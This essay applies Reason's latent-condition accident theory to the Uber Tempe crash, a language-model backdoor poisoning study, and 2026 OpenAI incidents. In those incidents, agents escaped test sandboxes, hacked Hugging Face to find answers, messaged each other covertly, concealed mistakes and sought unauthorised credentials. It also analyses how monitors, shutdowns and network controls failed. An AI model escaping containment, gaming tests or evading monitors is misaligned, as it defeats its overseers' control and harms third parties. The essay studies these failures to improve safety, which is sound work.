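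Once a product is in use, a company also needs a way to change it in response to evidence of problems. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified in 2021 that the company had systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about how Instagram's algorithms affected the mental health of teenage girls. If this is right, the latent condition was managerial, because the company had the information but did not act on it.

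### Who uses Reason's theory

Of these works, only Appicharla's builds on Reason. Kroll and colleagues dismiss the Swiss cheese model in a single sentence, as an older conception in which failure "is assumed to be random", and do not cite him. They list six organisational hazards instead:

- poor perception of risk
- incentives that favour growth over safety
- a permanent rush
- a culture that discourages bad news
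- the belief that safe components make a safe system
- the habit of pushing responsibility down to operators and users

Reason would have recognised most of this list. Kroll and colleagues define a hazard as a condition that can lead to an undesired outcome that has not yet happened, which is nearly the same as a latent condition. Their objection applies to Reason's simplified account from 2000, but not to his fuller theory from 1990.

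Their fifth hazard, that accidents can happen when every component works to specification, is a more serious challenge to Reason's theory. The Tempe crash partly supports their argument. The driving system reported no faults, the pause in braking worked as intended, and Volvo's system switched off when it was supposed to. A design that works as intended can still be a latent condition in Reason's sense, but an investigator who looks only for broken barriers could miss it.

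Kroll and colleagues use Tempe to illustrate the sixth hazard, although they wrongly call the victim a bicyclist. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and the paper calls her a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure. The description is fair about where the blame fell, but it should not obscure the finding that she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road.

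Barkett and colleagues also reach conclusions like Reason's without citing him. They start from the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster and coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way people depart from a safety standard, see nothing bad happen, and gradually come to regard the departure as normal. Engineers at NASA and its contractor had openly recorded erosion of the shuttle's rubber seals for years, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

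A latent condition is a state of affairs, and normalisation is a process that can keep such a condition in place after people have noticed it. Landsberg's account of Uber's cut to one operator describes a case of normalisation. He wrote that Uber dropped the second person partly because everything was going so well. Uber itself gave only the new tablet and the larger number of cars as its reasons.

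Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX:

- pressure to produce
- false assurance from past success
- organisational structures that keep safety information from the people who could act on it
- the erosion of independent oversight

They argue that all four now operate at once in AI companies, and they cite one of the OpenAI incidents of 2026 as a sign that the danger is real. Their boldest claim is that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those processes. For example, a team may run every required test while the standard for passing slips a little with each release.

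The claim is plausible, but their evidence cannot show how common such drift is. They chose three disasters because the records were good, and they acknowledge that these cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. Reason's nuclear reports had the same limitation. The Tempe crash does not settle the question either. Uber met the few legal requirements it faced but did not follow its own rules on drug testing and barely enforced its rule on phones.

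Barkett and colleagues also admit that what they see in AI companies could be honest learning. To tell the difference, they propose comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies. The companies are learning if the policies change when new safety information arrives, whereas loosening them when a competitor acts suggests normalisation. This comparison can be made before a disaster, so it is the kind of test Reason wanted in 1990.

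Roel Dobbe's 2022 chapter on system safety and AI draws instead on Leveson, who treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, whoever is responsible for a hazard needs the authority to act on it and feedback on whether the action is working. Dobbe argues that developers cannot make an AI system safe through model design alone, and that the analysis has to include the people who use the system and the institutions around them.

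Leveson's approach is more precise than Reason's about at least one aspect of the Tempe crash. Uber's managers had a rule against phones and could dismiss anyone who broke it, but they got almost no feedback on whether operators obeyed. Leveson's approach identifies this missing feedback, which is more specific than "weak supervision". Uber eventually added a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

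### Can a flaw inside a model be a latent condition?

The conditions described so far all lay in organisations or in design rules that an engineer could read. A trained model may also contain latent conditions in its weights, the billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on and that nobody wrote by hand.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported planting a dormant fault in language models. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, and otherwise behaved normally. With 100, the attack did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than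 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training text, but the extra text did not dilute their effect. The experiment did not establish whether the pattern holds for much larger models or more harmful behaviour.

The fault closely resembles a resident pathogen because it is present long before any harm, stays hidden in ordinary use, and is set off by a specific trigger. This comparison is an inference that the researchers did not draw themselves, and it fails in two ways. First, Reason's latent conditions come from mistaken or sensible decisions and meet their triggers by chance, whereas somebody planted this fault on purpose and chose its trigger, which makes it closer to sabotage than to an accident. Second, Reason held that a person with enough access and knowledge could assess pathogens in advance, but even the people who trained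 a model may be unable to find such a fault by inspecting its weights.

An accidental flaw avoids the first difficulty. If Uber's software kept relabelling the pedestrian because its training data contained too few people pushing bicycles at night, nobody planted that flaw, and it could have gone unnoticed through thousands of trips. It would therefore qualify as a latent condition. The second difficulty remains, but Reason's distinction between types and tokens offers a partial solution. The flaw in the weights is a token, and its type is whatever allowed it, such as a practice of collecting text from the internet without checking it, or a test programme with no jaywalkers. People make these decisions, and an auditor can examine them without being able to interpret the weights.

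## Finding latent conditions before an accident, and the OpenAI incidents of 2026

Accident reports cannot show whether people can find latent conditions in time, because they are written only after an accident. Reason therefore asked what an organisation would need to know about itself on an ordinary day, and how that knowledge would reach someone with the power to act on it.

### Four loops and three responses

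Reason sketched four feedback loops, channels that carry news of trouble to the people in charge. The first carries reports of accidents and injuries. Most organisations have it, but the reports arrive too late to prevent those events. The second carries the results of audits of unsafe acts, such as a count of workers who skip a check. Reason observed that these results usually go no higher than the supervisors. The third and fourth would report latent failures, such as an exhausted crew or a training department without enough instructors, before anybody does anything unsafe. He thought these two mattered most, and found that organisations rarely had them.

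Reason had some evidence that this kind of information matters. A 1983 study by Kjellén compared safe and unsafe companies that were alike in other respects. Senior managers' concern with safety distinguished the two groups best, and an effective safety information system came second. But safe companies may be better at both safety and paperwork. The result also doesn't show that bad readings in such a system come before accidents.

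Information about a problem also helps only if somebody acts on it. Reason borrowed a classification of responses to bad news from the American sociologist Ron Westrum. An organisation in denial punishes the people who report a problem, or keeps them on but disputes what they saw. One that chooses repair admits the problem but treats it as local, so it disciplines the operator or modifies the one machine that failed. One that chooses reform treats the problem as general and changes the whole system. Uber chose repair when it retrained or dismissed the operators it caught using their phones.

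### Tripod Delta

The best-known attempt to build the missing feedback loops is Tripod Delta, which psychologists at the universities of Leiden and Manchester, including Hudson and Reason, developed with funding from Shell. It sorts latent conditions into eleven general failure types: hardware, design, maintenance management, procedures, error-enforcing conditions (such as haste or fatigue), housekeeping, incompatible goals, communication, organisation, training and defences. Staff at a site answer a checklist of questions about each type, such as whether they recently had to wait for a tool. The answers produce a profile of how the site does on each type, and managers work on the worst few.

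Tripod Delta meets the first part of Reason's test because a team can fill in the checklist before any accident happens. The second part is whether bad scores come before accidents. Testing that would require scoring many sites, waiting several years and comparing their accident records, and a public study of that kind is hard to find. It would also be difficult to run, because serious accidents are rare and a company that acts on its bad scores spoils the comparison by making its worst sites safer. Tripod Delta looks like a sensible way to inspect a site, but its ability to predict accidents remains unproven.

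### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) left their test environment during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

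According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs came in late May, when an internal team saw agents in training using the internet and communicating with each other, although the company had given many of them no means of doing either. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that a second team found related evidence on 27 June after an automated alert. In early July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, closed a route it knew about and rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May, and the evaluations resumed.

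By 8 July the agents had regained internet access, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to Jackson and Ford, around 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The company connected the two events the next day and said publicly on 21 July that its models were involved.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The announcement also covered stronger isolation and wider monitoring, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold.

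On 20 September, despite the new measures, a model working on an information-search task made another unauthorised internet connection. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI conceded that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" (quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). The company again halted training of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

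During the second pause OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November it named four outside organisations that would assess its work from inside the company. It also set out its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, under the heading of defence in depth. These include an automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet, and a system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*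 (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### Conditions, triggers and defences

Most of the conditions behind the July attack were in place before the evaluation began. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work because it considered these its riskiest activities. That was a defensible way to use a limited resource, but it meant the monitors did not cover these evaluations, in which the company was encouraging models to attack software.

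The evaluations also lacked protections that OpenAI applies to the models its customers use, because they were meant to test what the models could do. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation by a factor of more than 100.

The test itself pushed the agents towards cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. Reason would have recognised their position as that of a worker with an impossible job and no acceptable way to stop. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages during the attack.

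The model probably had a latent condition too. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system, and the training rewarded this. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour.

The local trigger was comparatively ordinary. The company restarted the evaluation after the 5 July repair, with an unusually persistent model. The sandbox and the network restrictions then failed as defences, as did the company's internal reporting, although it had already produced two warnings. The late-May observation came through something like Reason's second loop and, as he described, went no further than the people who made it. Westrum's three responses don't quite cover this, because nobody seems to have denied the problem, but the people who could have ordered reform did not know its extent.

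The agents are harder to classify. Like the Chernobyl operators, they broke rules while doing a job, so their actions look like active failures. But they were also the hazard that the sandbox existed to contain, which makes them like the reactor too. Reason kept operators and hazards separate, and an investigator who treats the agents only as operators may put too much effort into correcting their behaviour and too little into containing them.

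### Which fixes removed a type

The difference between correcting a token and correcting a type separates OpenAI's responses fairly well.

| Response | What it addressed |
|---|---|
| Closing a known route and rebuilding the service in July | A token; agents regained access by the day the rebuild finished |
| Requiring monitoring for all training and evaluations that use tools, above a set level of capability | A type: monitoring that depended on which work seemed riskiest |
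| Clearer rules on who responds to a warning and who can stop a run | A type: weak escalation |
| Rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible | A type: pressure to finish at any cost |
| Abandoning the model from the September incident and starting a fresh training run | A token, except for the improvements to alignment training in the new run |
| Barring internet access during frontier training | A type, provided the barrier holds |

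The July repair is as clear a case of Reason's "tokenism" as his own examples. The security team did competent work on the immediate fault, but the conditions that had led agents to look for a way out did not change.

Correcting a type on paper is also easier than correcting it in practice. The August rules gave staff 30 minutes to show that an alert of the most serious kind was false, and otherwise expected them to pause the activity. If the September alert was of that kind, the response was about two hours late. The wider monitoring did work, since it produced an alert within minutes, whereas in July the company had taken more than a week to discover the attack. The failure was in stopping the activity once the alert had been raised. Reason admired organisations such as aircraft carriers, where people rehearse their emergency duties until they can switch to them at once. OpenAI's later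 35-second halt addresses the same weakness through automation, though a person still has to order it.

The broader ban on internet access would not have stopped the September model, which already had no permission to go online. The ban helps if engineers have removed the connections a model might use. OpenAI had said its August network controls were meant to ensure that a single breach would not by itself open the internet or other internal networks. That is the right aim against common-cause failure, but a month later one overlooked gap was enough to let the September model online.

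### Would anyone have seen it in May?

This sorting is done with the outcome known, so it is open to hindsight bias. OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have led to an earlier response. In late May the team had seen agents exchange messages and go online, but not attack another company. Cheating by models was already common enough that one more odd case might not have stood out.

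OpenAI's best evidence that it could have caught the agents has the same bias. The company found that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the July events to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they would naturally do well on those events. The finding shows that the agents left visible traces, but it is weak evidence of what the monitors of early July would have caught.

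The objection does not apply to some of the conditions, because an auditor could have found them without foreseeing the attack. Comparing the list of evaluations with the list of monitored systems would have revealed the missing coverage, and counting past results would have revealed the 198 unsolved tasks. Tripod checklists include questions of this kind, and an auditor could have asked them in April. But the auditor might not have ranked these conditions above many other shortcomings.

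People in the field disagree about how foreseeable the incidents were. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of them. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company's models had improved faster than it expected, but that it also had things to fix internally.

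The September incident is a fairer test, because by then OpenAI knew what it was looking for. It had spent weeks strengthening its defences and testing them with its own attacks, but it still missed the gap. Before restarting in October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own test environments. Reuters reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. So people could find latent flaws in advance when they searched hard enough, as Reason claimed, but they could not tell how many were left.

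One of the flaws the agents found in that exercise was a textbook resident pathogen. It was a security flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had already fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security problem. But they had not released a new version, so users kept running the faulty one for months.

### A hazard that searches

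Reason's theory relies on hazards meeting a system's flaws by chance, as the tide did at Zeebrugge and the cold did before the Challenger launch. He wrote that in a well-protected system the probability of an isolated action getting through every defence is "vanishingly small".

An agent pursuing a goal can get through layered defences in far fewer tries than chance would take. In the earlier example of four independent defences that each fail one time in ten, a chance event gets through only when all four fail at once, which takes 10,000 tries on average. An agent that can keep its progress after each success needs about ten tries at each defence, or forty altogether. Several agents that share what they learn can divide those forty tries among them. These figures are only an illustration, and a defence with no hole would withstand any number of tries. But the OpenAI agents shared discoveries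 and picked up where others had left off, so their case is closer to the forty-try calculation than to the 10,000-try one.

This is a serious limit on the Swiss cheese picture. If the hazard searches for holes, the fact that they seldom line up is little reassurance, and the time between creating a flaw and suffering its consequences may shrink from years to days. Security engineers have long planned for this kind of hazard. Phil Wylie, a security consultant quoted in CPO Magazine, advises companies to assume that the model will try to get out and to design the environment accordingly.

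Reason's account of why people commit unsafe acts holds up better. The agents searched hard mostly on tasks that no model had solved, and much less with the usual customer safeguards in place. Some agents came across the unauthorised messages and declined to join in. An AI company can therefore reduce searching by changing the work, much as a ferry company can reduce oversights by hiring more crew. The AI company still needs to design its defences expecting some searching. The break-out exercise during the second pause suggests that it could also use the same searching ability to test its own defences first, a remedy Reason did not have.

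### Incident reporting for general-purpose AI

Lawmakers have begun to create versions of Reason's loops for general-purpose AI, starting with the first. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to CPO Magazine, a bill in Illinois would require reports of critical safety failures within 72 hours and a yearly outside audit of safeguards. Rules like these mostly produce reports after something has gone badly wrong.

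In September OpenAI added a process closer to the second loop. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will investigate and publish cases of models behaving in ways it did not intend, including cases whose significance is uncertain. Any employee can flag a case for review. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complicated cases involving other organisations take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them, which addresses the failure of late May quite directly.

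The first six reports described behaviour such as models concealing mistakes or looking for credentials they had no permission to use. The earliest case dated from October 2025. OpenAI said it had observed all six in the previous six months, so if both statements are exact, it took about five months to notice the earliest one. Outsiders also learned of incidents late. An agent got past restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

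The scheme is voluntary, and Chen said that the industry has no common standard for disclosure, which makes types harder to find. Six reports from one company describe six tokens, and readers cannot tell whether other developers have the same weaknesses unless those developers report under similar headings. A governance document cannot replace such reports. On 28 May, two days after an agent in training first reached the internet without permission, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

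Reason's third and fourth loops require someone to examine the organisation before an incident, and an insider may be poorly placed to do it. After the July attack, OpenAI invited outsiders from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Jackson and Ford point out that three researchers had six days to examine more than a million messages. By comparison, the NTSB spent twenty months on a case involving one car. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to an OpenAI model that had taken part in the events. OpenAI also limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings of May and most of the time in which the latent conditions formed.

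The arrangement OpenAI announced in November is closer to what Reason wanted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who will work on site to examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, within a scope they agree on with OpenAI. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have weakened its monitoring, Reuters reports. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.
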